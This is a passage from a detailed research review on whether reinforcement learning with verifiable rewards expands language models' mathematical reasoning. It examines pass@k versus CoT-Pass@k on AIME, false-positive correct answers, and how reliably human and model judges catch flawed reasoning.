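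When solutions were graded automatically, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct's pass@N on AIME was far above its best-of-N. The gap shrank considerably when people checked the reasoning, so a good part of the extra coverage came from answers without valid reasoning. This is the strongest evidence from human readers that ordinary pass@k overstates what a model can do at large k.

The false positive rate varied with the model and the benchmark. On AIME, the general-purpose Llama models had higher rates than the mathematical Qwen models, and even the 70B Llama had a higher rate than the 1.5B Qwen. The Llama models more often skipped essential reasoning or made logical errors. One Llama solution listed the steps of counting the cases, deriving a formula, simplifying it and computing a ratio, but carried out none of them before giving the correct answer, 245. For the 72B Qwen model, the false positive rate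 rose with the difficulty of the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues compared different model families and left out models that write very long chains. They did not compare any model before and after RLVR, so they did not test whether a base model, which has had less training in mathematics, has more false positives than its tuned version.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable finding in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, which compared a base model, a distilled model and an RL-tuned one on 60 AIME problems with 640 attempts each. They inspected a random sample of outputs and found that valid reasoning generally supported most of the correct answers, especially at larger k. They give no sample size, counts or breakdown by model, so this finding adds little to the comparison. A random sample of correct answers also comes mostly from problems that a model solves often,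 where lucky answers are least common.

Human grading of stronger models confirms that models with similar final-answer accuracy can differ widely in the quality of their reasoning. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people judged the proofs behind correct answers to competition problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar answer accuracy but differed significantly in how often their proofs were valid. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by only about 8%, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a paper on using AI in mathematical research. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49% of the questions and scored 75% on final answers, though the second figure covers only the 45 questions that have both kinds of grading. Two models with identical pass@k curves could therefore have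 quite different CoT-Pass@k curves.

### Lucky answers on both sides

RL-tuned models also reach correct answers by bad reasoning. Mang and colleagues had four annotators read correct answers from a 4B Qwen3 model that they had tuned with ordinary answer-only rewards. The annotators sorted what they found into six types:

| Flaw in a solution with a correct answer | Count |
|---|---|
| Applies an operation without checking that it is allowed | 34 |
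| Unsound method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Generalises from a few cases | 21 |
| Jumps to the right result without a derivation | 21 |
| Relies on an unproven assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| Makes an error that does not affect the answer | 15 |

In the test of answering without written reasoning, the model's 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with jumps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. The model may therefore have guessed some of the answers it jumped to.

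Mang and colleagues then collected 32 problems that the tuned model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with valid reasoning. They gave them to commercial models, and people found false positives in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are weak evidence of how the commercial models usually perform, because the problems were chosen from those on which the smaller, tuned model never reasoned validly.

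Three problems in a study by a different Deng show how such errors can affect a comparison. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) applied RLVR to Mathstral-7B, a mathematical model that already follows instructions. Each training prompt also contained a smaller model's wrong solution to a different problem. Deng then drew 4,096 samples per AIME problem from the base model and from the tuned one.

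The first problem is to find the last three digits of the number of divisors of 17017¹⁷ that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 12. The base model never got it right, and the tuned model did 74 times. In the solution Deng prints, the tuned model factorises 17017 as 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, works out which exponents may be odd or even, and counts 18 × 9 × 9 × 18 = 26,244 divisors, which gives the answer 244. The reasoning is valid, so this is the kind of new solution the dispute is about.

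On the second problem, the base model again had no correct answers and the tuned model had six. The task is to count triples (a, b, c) of positive integers up to 3⁶ for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. The printed solution relies on x³ and x always leaving the same remainder when divided by 27, which is false for x = 2. Near the end, it gives 27 × 545 as 14,735 instead of 14,715, and only because of this error does the result end in 735, the correct answer. The judges found no valid solution among the six, but the six correct answers still gave the tuned model a pass@1,024 of 84% on this problem.

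The result is reversed on the third problem, which asks for the probability that two players each receive two coins before a third receives any. The base model had six correct answers, all reached through wrong reasoning, and the tuned model had none. Under the ordinary count, this is a problem that the model could no longer solve after training. The chain of thought printed in the paper adds 1/9, 1/18 and 1/18 to get 7/18, when the sum is 2/9. It later multiplies 7/18 by 1/27 to get 7/54, which is the correct answer to the problem, although the product is 7/486.

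The tuned model gains two of these problems and loses one when solutions are judged by their final answers, but gains one and loses none when only valid chains of reasoning count. The stricter count therefore removes one false gain and one false loss.

Deng's broader verdicts come mainly from two model judges, with manual review of some disputed cases, so they are not human readings in the same sense as the others. One judge rated only 5 of the 74 solutions with correct answers to the divisor problem as rigorous and the remaining 69 as wrong. This weakens the evidence for even the clearest gain, because a difference of 74 to 0 is very unlikely to be chance, but 5 to 0 could be. If both models were equally likely to write a valid solution, all five would come from the tuned model one time in 32, and Deng chose this problem from 60 as a striking example.

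### How strict the reader is

Readers often have to decide how much a chain may leave out. One problem in the Minerva study asks for the product sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) · sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). The model replaced the two factors with 0.9 and 0.1 and got 0.09, which is correct. The factors are really about 0.805 and 0.112, but the products are equal because sin(x + y) · sin(x − y) = sin²x − sin²y. Lewkowycz and colleagues classed the chain as correct with unexplained steps, apparently assuming that the model had used this identity. A stricter reader would call the solution a false positive because both substituted values are false.

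Even with written rules, readers can disagree about whether a solution is valid. Wang and colleagues allowed their annotators to ignore minor errors that do not affect the answer. Yet in one of their examples of a false positive, the model gives ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318 instead of about 3.847. The solution needs only the whole-number part of the sum, which is 3 either way.

Readers may also judge a chain more leniently if they know that its answer is correct or which model wrote it. Yue and colleagues do not report hiding either fact from their readers. One of the two base-model chains they present as correct is for a problem about 900 residents and their possessions. The right equation is 2,024 − 905 − 3x = 900, which gives x = 73. After two failed attempts, the model writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and it still gets 73.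 The method is sound, and many teachers would give it most of the marks. But the written steps are incorrect, and Wen and colleagues' judge would have to list both wrong numbers as calculation errors.

Besides applying different standards, readers make simple mistakes. People judging proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus* were right about 90% of the time. With six or seven problems per model, one misjudged chain can change the result by as much as the difference between the models.

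Yue and colleagues checked whether each problem had at least one valid chain, which is what coverage requires, whereas Brown and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, judged individual solutions. A base model could therefore pass Yue and colleagues' test on nearly every problem even if most of its correct answers rest on bad reasoning, and RLVR could greatly improve the typical chain without adding any problems to the model's coverage.

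## What model judges found

A model judge can read tens of thousands of chains of thought, far more than the few dozen that people can read. Wen and colleagues used one to repeat the large-k comparison for two 32-billion-parameter models. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, has only been pretrained. The RL-tuned model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, is the same model after training with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers.

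They tested both models on five benchmarks, with k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23 and up to 128 on MATH-500 and Minerva. They report that when only final answers are checked, the base model quickly catches up with the tuned one and even overtakes it as k increases, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@k, the tuned model leads at every k on both AIME sets but has no clear lead on the other three benchmarks.

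### The lead on AIME

For each AIME problem, Wen and colleagues list how many of a model's 1,024 solutions had the correct answer and how many of those a judge approved. The judge for these counts is gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, under the majority-correct rule. Putting the counts into the formulas for pass@k and CoT-Pass@k gives these scores:

| Score (%) | k = 1 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
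|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@k, base | 9 | 66 | 87 |
| AIME 2024, pass@k, RL-tuned | 51 | 83 | 90 |
| AIME 2024, CoT-Pass@k, base | 6 | 37 | 50 |
| AIME 2024, CoT-Pass@k, RL-tuned | 30 | 68 | 77 |
| AIME 2025, pass@k, base | 4 | 50 | 77 |
| AIME 2025, pass@k, RL-tuned | 36 | 74 | 87 |
| AIME 2025, CoT-Pass@k, base | 2 | 25 | 30 |
| AIME 2025, CoT-Pass@k, RL-tuned | 30 | 61 | 77 |

In these samples, the base model does not overtake the tuned one on either AIME set, even by final answers alone. At k = 1,024, it is one problem behind on AIME 2024 and three behind on AIME 2025. Counting only validly reasoned solutions therefore widens the tuned model's existing lead, to 27 points on AIME 2024 and 47 on AIME 2025, rather than reversing a crossover.

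Yue and colleagues had found that the same tuned model scored below its base model on AIME 2024 at the largest k. A difference of one problem can easily change sign between runs. Of the 26 AIME 2024 problems that the base model solved, it answered three correctly only once each, and a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,024 would count as solved in only 63% of runs of 1,024 samples.

The next table compares the two models problem by problem.

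| Number of problems at 1,024 samples | 2024, correct answer | 2024, approved chain | 2025, correct answer | 2025, approved chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 24 | 15 | 21 | 9 |
| Only the RL-tuned model | 3 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Only the base model | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

When only final answers are checked, training seems to have left the model unable to solve four problems it could solve before. The judge rejected all of the base model's solutions to those four that had correct answers, so the stricter count shows no loss. If neither model had an advantage, all eight differences in 2024 would favour the same model about once in 128 trials, and all fourteen in 2025 about once in 8,192.

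Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the lead, but mistakes by the judge could still matter. For some problems, the tuned model's credit depends on very few approvals. On one 2024 problem it gave the correct answer 483 times and the judge approved only one chain, which could well be a mistake. A test that favours the base model credits the tuned model only with problems on which it has at least ten approved chains, but lets the base model keep all of its credit. The tuned model still leads by 20 problems to 15 in 2024 and by 16 to 9 in 2025.

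Wrong rejections are the greater threat to the result. On 25 problems across the two years, the base model produced correct answers, 496 in total, but no approved chain. A single valid chain would be enough to give it credit for a problem. The oddest case is Problem 9 of the first 2025 exam (each year has two exams of 15 problems). The base model answered it correctly 160 times and the tuned model 154 times, but the judge approved none of the base model's chains and 136 of the tuned model's. Either the base model has a reliable but unsound route to the answer, or the judge repeatedly rejects chains over something harmless. A person could probably tell which by reading a handful of the 160 solutions, but Wen and colleagues print none of them.

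The base model never got six of the tuned model's 22 extra problems right, so those six don't depend on how the judge treated the base model. They depend only on whether the judge was right to approve the tuned model's chains, and on five of the six it approved between one and five chains.

Wen and colleagues also ran the comparison with their original 8B judge and with gpt-oss-20b. The tuned model was ahead of the base model on both AIME sets under all three judges, though the two gpt-oss judges were slightly stricter than the 8B judge.

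### Flawed solutions from the tuned model

Despite the tuned model's lead, the judge approved the reasoning in only 58% of its correct answers on AIME 2024, compared with 64% of the base model's. The base model's share is higher because most of its correct answers come from the easier problems. Wen and colleagues define P(CC|CA) as the average of the shares for each problem, which is 47% for the tuned model and 30% for the base model. On AIME 2025, the tuned model is ahead even without averaging by problem, at 83% to 49%.

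On a few problems, the tuned model almost always gets the right answer, but its reasoning chains rarely pass. It answered Problem 7 of the first 2024 exam correctly in 1,023 of 1,024 attempts, but only 127 of the chains passed. The base model answered correctly 150 times, and 53 of those chains passed, a rate nearly three times as high. On Problem 15 of the same exam, the tuned model answered correctly 1,010 times, and 48 chains passed.

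The counts also allow a comparison with the human readings. Applying the criterion that Yue and colleagues used for rarely solved problems (more than 0% but less than 5% of samples correct) to Wen and colleagues' counts gives:

| Rarely solved problems with at least one approved chain | Base model | RL-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7 of 17 | 2 of 5 |
| AIME 2025 | 5 of 18 | 5 of 8 |

Yue and colleagues' readers found valid chains of reasoning on 5 of 6 such problems for a 7B base model, a much higher share than 7 of 17. Yue and colleagues had removed problems that looked easy to guess, which should raise the share, and their readers may have been more lenient than gpt-oss-120b. With only six problems, luck could also account for much of the gap.

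On AIME 2024, the judge accepts the two models' rare successes at almost the same rate. The tuned model leads there mainly because it has few rare successes. It gets 22 of the 30 problems right in more than 5% of its attempts, while the base model does so on 9. A model that solves a problem hundreds of times has hundreds of chances to write one acceptable chain of reasoning.

### What the authors checked by hand

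Wen and colleagues inspected difficult cases themselves and agreed that the errors the judge found should disqualify the solutions. They print ten examples (six from AIME, two from AMC23 and two from MATH-500) and have released the judge's AIME verdicts as a public dataset.

Each of five of the six AIME examples shows the base model's only correct answer to its problem in 1,024 attempts, so a reader can check all the reasoning behind the base model's credit on those problems. The base model answered the sixth, the hyperbola problem, correctly 18 times.

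One of the five problems is to count the rectangles whose sides lie on sides or diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon. The base model counts 36 sides and diagonals, although there are 66. Its stated plan is to choose two pairs of parallel lines, but it then counts the ways to choose any two of the 36 lines, which is 630. It halves this to avoid double counting and gets 315, the correct answer.

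Another asks for the probability that a regular octagon, with each corner coloured red or blue at random, can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The base model counts the suitable colourings by number of blue corners:

| Blue corners | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's count | 1 | 8 | 20 | 40 | 46 | 115 |
| Correct count | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 22 | 115 |

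With three blue corners, there are six ways to move one blue corner onto another, so at most six of the seven possible rotations fail and all 56 colourings work. The same argument covers all 28 colourings with two blue corners. The base model wrongly excludes colourings with adjacent blue corners, then overcounts the last case by exactly the number it left out.

In the two examples from AIME 2025, the answer appears without reasoning that supports it. One chain adds 468/17, 312/5, 144 and 288 and writes 588, the correct answer, but the terms add up to about 522. The other writes a Python program and gives its output as 259, with no sign that the program ran. AIME 2025 came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model probably did not recall these two answers. A uniform guesser would hit any given AIME answer about once in 1,024 tries, and the base model has exactly one correct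 answer on six of the 2025 problems.

The examples from the easier benchmarks show that a correct answer is weak evidence of valid reasoning when the answer is a small number. One AMC23 problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The only pair is a = 1/2 and b = 1. The base model also answers "one", but it finds the wrong pair, a = b = 1/√8. Mang and colleagues included the same problem in the challenge set they gave to commercial models. Claude 4 Sonnet found the right pair by trial and declared it the only one, GPT-5 overlooked a zero denominator, and o4-mini made a mistake in a substitution.

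These examples show that the base model produces false positives and that the judge can catch them. But all ten are rejected solutions from the base model, so they don't test whether the judge was right to approve the thousands of solutions that give the tuned model its score, or whether it would reject similar mistakes in the tuned model's longer solutions.

### Benchmarks without a lead

On MATH-500 and AMC23, the stricter count makes much less difference to the comparison, because the base model also finds approved solutions given enough attempts. On Minerva, the tuned model shows no improvement. Wen and colleagues offer explanations for all three results but do not test them.

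For MATH-500 and AMC23, they suggest that the problems are easy enough for the base model to solve with its existing knowledge, or that the problems were in its pretraining data and it can eventually recall the solutions. They acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the training data. In either case, the base model would score near 100% at large k, leaving the tuned model little room to lead.

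The lead is larger on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which fits Wen and colleagues' suggestion that older benchmarks suffer from memorisation. However, the base model's pass@1 on the 2025 problems is less than half its pass@1 on the 2024 ones, so those problems may just be harder for it. A better test would compare old and new problems of matched difficulty.

They attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch with the training problems, which included neither physics questions nor free-form answers. This is plausible, and adding physics problems to the training set would test it. But AIME consists of mathematics problems with integer answers, like those in training. If the explanation is right, the clear leads on AIME would be evidence that the model reasons better on that kind of problem, not that its abilities have expanded in general.

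The Minerva results also fit poorly with the argument about guessing. Minerva's free-form answers are harder to get right by luck, so if lucky guesses were hiding a broad advantage of the tuned model, one would expect that advantage to be easiest to see there. It does not appear under either count.

Wen and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, its RL-tuned version. The base model in this pair had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek's R1. RLVR raised pass@1 on AIME, but at large k there was no distinct gap between the two models on AIME 2024 or 2025, even under CoT-Pass@k.

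They suggest this may be because distillation had already taught the model most of what answer-only rewards can teach in mathematics. The two pairs differ in too many other ways to test this, including model size, training data and training method. A direct test would start from one pretrained model, distil one copy and not the other, and then apply the same RLVR to both. RLVR still had benefits after distillation in programming, where a related Skywork model kept a lead over the same distilled model.

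The clear CoT-Pass@k lead in mathematics therefore comes from one pair of models on two years of AIME, 60 problems in total. Wen and colleagues argue that only hard, uncontaminated benchmarks can show that training extended a model's ability. That is reasonable where the base model's score is already close to perfect, but it doesn't apply to Minerva or the Skywork pair. Setting a benchmark aside after seeing its result is also less convincing than predicting where a lead should appear.

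### From the preprint to the conference paper

The 2025 preprint called pass@k a flawed measure of reasoning. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 limits this criticism to mathematics. It treats pass@k as reliable for programming, where a program has to run and pass tests, and uses standard pass@k there.

The stricter count, CoT-Pass@k, therefore has a narrower purpose in the final paper than in the preprint. It now corrects for a particular weakness of mathematics benchmarks with short answers, rather than a general fault in how researchers compare models. In the final abstract, Wen and colleagues say that RLVR "can extend the reasoning boundary" in mathematics and coding, which could be true even if some models and benchmarks showed no extension.

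The preprint also described the tuned model as consistently producing rigorous chains of reasoning. The final version drops that description, which the AIME 2024 counts would not support, since gpt-oss-120b rejected 42% of the tuned model's solutions that reached the correct answer.

### Rewarding reasoning instead of answers

Mang and colleagues also report a large difference under a strict count, but between two trained models. They used PPO to train two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a purely pretrained model, for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. One copy was rewarded for its answer alone, as is usual, and the other was rewarded according to a score for its whole solution.

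That score came from a ten-point marking scheme, which Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote separately for each problem. Each scheme gave credit for steps such as checking a condition or linking a result to the conclusion, and was meant to be fair to any valid method. Gemini then marked sample solutions, and a 4B model learned to reproduce its marks. This smaller model supplied the rewards during training, and the two runs were otherwise the same.

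With Gemini again as judge, verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was 26.7% for the model rewarded for its answers and 62.6% for the model rewarded for its reasoning. The first model's verified score seemed to level off near N = 64, while its ordinary pass@N kept rising.

Much of this improvement also appears when the reasoning isn't checked. Ordinary scores were 31.2 points above verified scores for the answer-rewarded model and 21.3 points above for the other, which puts the ordinary scores at about 58% and 84%. The second model therefore scored 26 points higher on final answers alone, and counting only validly reasoned solutions widens the difference by about 10 points.

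The kinds of mistakes changed too. Across the test solutions, jumps to a correct result without a derivation fell from 175 to 50, and operations applied without checking that they were allowed fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small slips.

Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the example marks and judged the results. If a model was trained towards Gemini's preferences, its scores from Gemini could improve more than its reasoning. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human annotators and found no sign that Gemini favoured the model trained on its schemes.

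These results don't settle the dispute over RLVR, because Mang and colleagues do not report a verified score for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base. The answer-rewarded model's 26.7% could be well above the base model's score or below it. The rise to 62.6% shows that a different reward can produce much better verified coverage from the same starting point, but it doesn't show how much the usual reward raises or lowers that coverage.

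### What a lead at every k can establish

Both sides agree that RLVR makes models more reliable, so the tuned model's lead at small k is expected. Wen and colleagues' result bears on the dispute only at large k, where the base model has had hundreds of attempts. The results at different values of k are not independent confirmations, because every point on a curve comes from the same 1,024 samples.

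The base model's CoT-Pass@1024 of 30% on AIME 2025 means that the judge approved none of its chains of thought on 21 of the 30 problems. Even if every verdict is right, the model might still occasionally solve those problems by valid reasoning. With no success in 1,024 independent attempts at a problem, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate for that problem is about 0.3%.

One valid chain of reasoning is enough to prove that a model can produce it, but failing to find one never proves that the model can't. A base model that produces a valid solution once in 1,000 attempts would produce none in 1,024 attempts 36% of the time, but would almost certainly produce at least one in 10,000. If the rate were one in 10,000, 1,024 attempts would yield no valid solution nine times out of ten. The examples of sound reasoning that Yue and colleagues printed for the hardest AIME 2024 problems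 came from 2,048 samples.

Wen and colleagues found no approved chains from this base model on certain problems within 1,024 attempts. That does not establish their broader claim that the chains produced after RLVR cannot be sampled directly from base models.

The curves show no sign that the base model is about to catch up, though. Going from 512 to 1,024 samples on AIME 2024 raises CoT-Pass@k by about 4 points for the base model and 5 for the tuned model. On AIME 2025, the gains are 1 point for the base model and 4 for the tuned one. The base model would probably need far more than 1,024 samples to catch up on this measure, if it ever does.

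On some problems, RLVR greatly increased the rate of valid solutions, whatever the base model's true rate was. In Problem 2 of the first 2025 exam, the judge approved 978 of the tuned model's 1,024 chains and none of the base model's. If the base model could solve the problem validly once in 1,000 attempts, RLVR raised that rate almost a thousandfold. It is unclear from these samples whether the base model could find a valid solution that rarely or not at all.

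## Whether the model judges detect bad reasoning

The tuned model's lead on AIME depends on a model judge's verdicts. Wen and colleagues manually checked mostly rejections, and the several judges they used could share a weakness. A more direct test is to damage good solutions in known ways and check whether the judge detects the damage.

### Good solutions with errors put in

Taşaltı and colleagues ran this test in September 2026, using the original instructions and three judgments per solution. They started from 720 solutions with correct answers by two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Both ran in thinking mode, in which a model writes long working before its reply. The problems came from AIME 2026 in English, Portuguese and Turkish, from a Turkish olympiad and from Portuguese school exams. A program then made four damaged copies of each solution:

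- One copy has a single wrong number, placed between 40% and 70% of the way through. The final answer stays correct.
- One lacks the last quarter of the chain, with the correct answer put back at the end.
- One has a wrong final answer after an untouched chain.
- One has the same wrong value everywhere the correct answer appeared, so that the chain and the final answer agree.

Each wrong number differs from the number it replaces in one of three ways: it is off by one or two, has two digits swapped, or has one digit changed.

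Three judges assessed all 3,600 versions: DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and the 8B judge from the original study. The table shows how often each accepted a solution under the majority rule.

| Solutions accepted (%) | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| Wrong number mid-chain, correct answer | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter missing, correct answer | 85 | 92 | 87 |
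| Wrong final answer only | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Wrong answer carried through the chain | 25 | 54 | 62 |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning chain did not measurably change any judge's acceptance rate. When the wrong number was at the end, the rate fell by 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 points for Qwen3.6, but the original judge still accepted most of the solutions.

The last two rows suggest that V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rely partly on whether the final answer matches the chain. When only the final answer is wrong, a judge can reject the solution by noticing the mismatch. Carrying the wrong value through the chain removes the mismatch but damages more of the mathematics, so a judge that followed the derivation should accept these copies no more often. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted them more often. The original judge didn't, but it accepted most wrong answers in both forms.

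Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that the two larger judges' verdicts depend mainly on whether the chain agrees with the answer. That seems too strong for V4-Flash. Restoring the agreement recovered only about 7 of the 75 points lost, and V4-Flash still rejected three quarters of these copies. It may have computed the right answer itself, or detected a calculation that no longer gave the stated result. The size of the error also mattered, as V4-Flash accepted 34% of the consistent wrong answers within 1% of the true value but only 9% of those more than double it.

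CoT-Pass@k sends only solutions with correct answers to the judge, so the wrong-answer rows describe cases that don't affect the score. The second row matters most for the score, but how bad it looks depends on how serious one changed digit is. A lenient reader might call it a typing slip, and in a long chain it may fall in a side calculation that the answer doesn't need. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the changed number. The missing quarter is a larger fault, though a model may already have derived the answer before that point.

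### Checking the answer instead of the argument

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, used faults that are harder to dismiss as slips. They built 1,001 solutions to school and competition problems, each with a correct answer but flawed reasoning. Some solutions use a fact missing from the problem. Others have steps out of order, omit an essential step, or argue in a circle. They gave nine commercial and open models a marking scheme with worked examples of such faults.

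Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and caught at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse when the reasoning was flawed but the answer was right. OpenAI's o1 marked down 25% of these solutions, GPT-5 marked down 52%, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, marked down 83%. On an easier subset, 195 American adults caught 74.5% of such solutions, only about 6 percentage points below their success rate at solving the problems.

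Sun and colleagues suggest that the models tend to solve the problem themselves, find that the answers match, and then accept the steps despite their flaws. To test this on four open-weight models, they added 1 to the answer in flawed solutions that a model had approved, leaving the reasoning unchanged. This reversed the verdict of gpt-oss-20b, one of the judges in Wen and colleagues' study, 70% of the time. In a second experiment, they kept the text the same and replaced only the model's internal activity at the answer with the activity a wrong answer produces. That reversed 56% of gpt-oss-20b's approvals, so the correct answer was one cause of them.

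Some of the labels are debatable. In one example, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution labeled "circular" invents a Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium and asserts that there are 20 trucks, but it also states that 20 and its double make 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it doesn't contain. The solution is heavily padded, but it includes a check of the answer. Correct steps in the wrong order may also be enough to establish an answer, and a chain needs only to do that to be valid here. Solutions with missing steps are a clearer test, and all nine models did poorly on them, as did the human graders, who were close to chance.

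### Short chains and missing steps

Judges do better when the chain is short and they are told which step to check. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions, typically about 13 steps long, in which people had marked every step as correct. They had another model rewrite one middle step of each solution so that it no longer followed from the previous one. Each judge then saw the solution up to that step and judged whether the step followed. GPT-4.1 caught 83% of the bad steps, o4-mini 92% and DeepSeek-V3.1 95%. When the rewrite changed only numbers, o4-mini caught 93%.

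This result is very different from that for Qwen3.6 and V4-Flash, which accepted chains with a changed number as readily as unedited ones. Both the models and the task differ. On four of the five benchmarks in Taşaltı and colleagues' test, the typical solution was 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, and the judge had no indication of where the error was. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also missed the changed numbers in the Portuguese exam solutions, which were typically 3,700 tokens long.

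Asking a judge to search the whole chain can lead it to report errors that aren't there. When Mittal and Arike asked the same three models to find the faulty step in a complete solution, the models reported one in 88% to 94% of the damaged solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the flawless ones. A request to find the error probably encourages a judge to report one. The instructions in the CoT-Pass@k study also ask for a list of issues, but Taşaltı and colleagues' judges still approved at least 90% of the unedited solutions, so the same wording doesn't make every judge harsh.

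Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps from each solution and asked model judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. The judges still gave about 3 on average. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see which steps were missing.

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of model judges accepting an incomplete step and rejecting a valid one. In one logic puzzle, a conclusion follows from two facts and a rule that connects them. A model's solution cited the facts but left out the rule. Several model judges accepted the step, apparently because they supplied the rule from the problem themselves. In another solution, a model combined three statements in one valid step: one of two things is true, the first implies a conclusion, and the second implies the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected this step, although a logic program confirmed it.

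A model judge would raise a terse base model's score by filling gaps in its reasoning and lower it by rejecting compressed steps. Nobody has measured which effect is larger on the reasoning chains in Wen and colleagues' comparison.

### The difference between the two scores

If a judge approved every solution with a correct answer, CoT-Pass@k would equal pass@k. The difference between the two therefore measures how much the judge changes the result, but not whether its rejections are correct. Taşaltı and colleagues measured this difference at k = 64 for two generations of models on the three AIME sets and the Turkish olympiad.

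The older generation consisted of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at 7 and 32 billion parameters. With Qwen3.6 as judge, their CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points below their pass@64. For the newer generation, made up of small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, the difference was 4.1 points. For Qwen3.5-9B-Base, it was zero on all four benchmarks.

Two things shrink the difference. First, Qwen3.6 approved 62% of the older models' correct answers and 95% of the newer models'. Second, the newer models usually have dozens of correct solutions to each problem they solve, and the problem counts as solved if the judge approves any one of them. The judge rejected every solution in only 1 of the 287 cases where a newer model solved a problem at least 33 times in 64 attempts, compared with 80 of the 116 cases where an older model solved a problem at most 8 times.

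Even where a model had only one or two correct solutions to a problem, Qwen3.6 approved 23% of the older models' solutions and 66% of the newer models', so the number of correct solutions doesn't explain the whole difference. The newer models may reason better, or they may write in a style that the judges tend to approve. Taşaltı and colleagues' comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two generations differ in many respects. Either way, CoT-Pass@k adds little to pass@k for the newer models.

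Token limits on the tested models can also create or hide a difference. At a limit of 16,384 tokens, turning on thinking mode lowered the two Qwen3.5 models' average pass@64 on the English AIME from 91.7% to 40.0%, because 87% of their solutions were cut off. Raising the limit to 65,536 increased the average to 96.7%. With Qwen3.6 as judge, CoT-Pass@64 equalled pass@64 at both limits, so the stricter count did not reveal that the token limit had caused the lower score.

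Judges can also reach their length limit before finishing a judgment. Gemma 4 failed to finish between a third and a half of its judgments on the Qwen3.5 models' thinking-mode solutions to the competition problems. Across all the newer models in thinking mode, the average difference was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6 judging the same solutions. Counting Gemma 4's unfinished judgments as approvals removes 93% of the 5.7 points, but this is an upper limit on their effect because some of them would have ended in rejection.

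The same correction changes the older models' results much less. It leaves at least 15.2 of the 19.7 points lost under Qwen3.6 and 18.6 of the 20.1 lost under the original judge. Most of the older models' loss therefore comes from actual rejections.

### The effect on the tuned model's lead

Taşaltı and colleagues did not rerun the comparison between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, but they did test the base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Their results for it don't look like those of judges that ignore the chain of thought.

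| Pass@64 minus CoT-Pass@64 (points) | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 | V4-Flash | Original 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 15.6 | 13.9 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 20.5 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.1 | 23.0 | 23.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 20.5 | 20.5 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

Every solution behind these figures has a correct answer, so the judges must have rejected solutions for something other than a wrong answer. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 each rejected more than a third of the older models' solutions. The four judges come from three developers and agree closely, so the high rejection rates are unlikely to be a quirk of one judge. The rejections could still be wrong, because all four judges could reject solutions for the same harmless feature.

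Untidy writing does not seem to explain the loss. Judges might mark base models down for it, because these models have had no training in setting out a solution for a reader, but the instruction-tuned models have had that training and lost as much. The result also shows that further training does not always reduce the loss, so a high approval rate after RLVR would need its own explanation. Neither inference replaces a test on the RLVR-tuned model itself.

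The most plausible explanation for the difference between the two sets of results is that natural errors are often more obvious than inserted ones, and so easier for a judge to catch. The damaged copies differ from a strong model's solution by as little as one digit, whereas Qwen2.5-32B's rejected solutions contain mistakes as plain as calling a rhombus a square.

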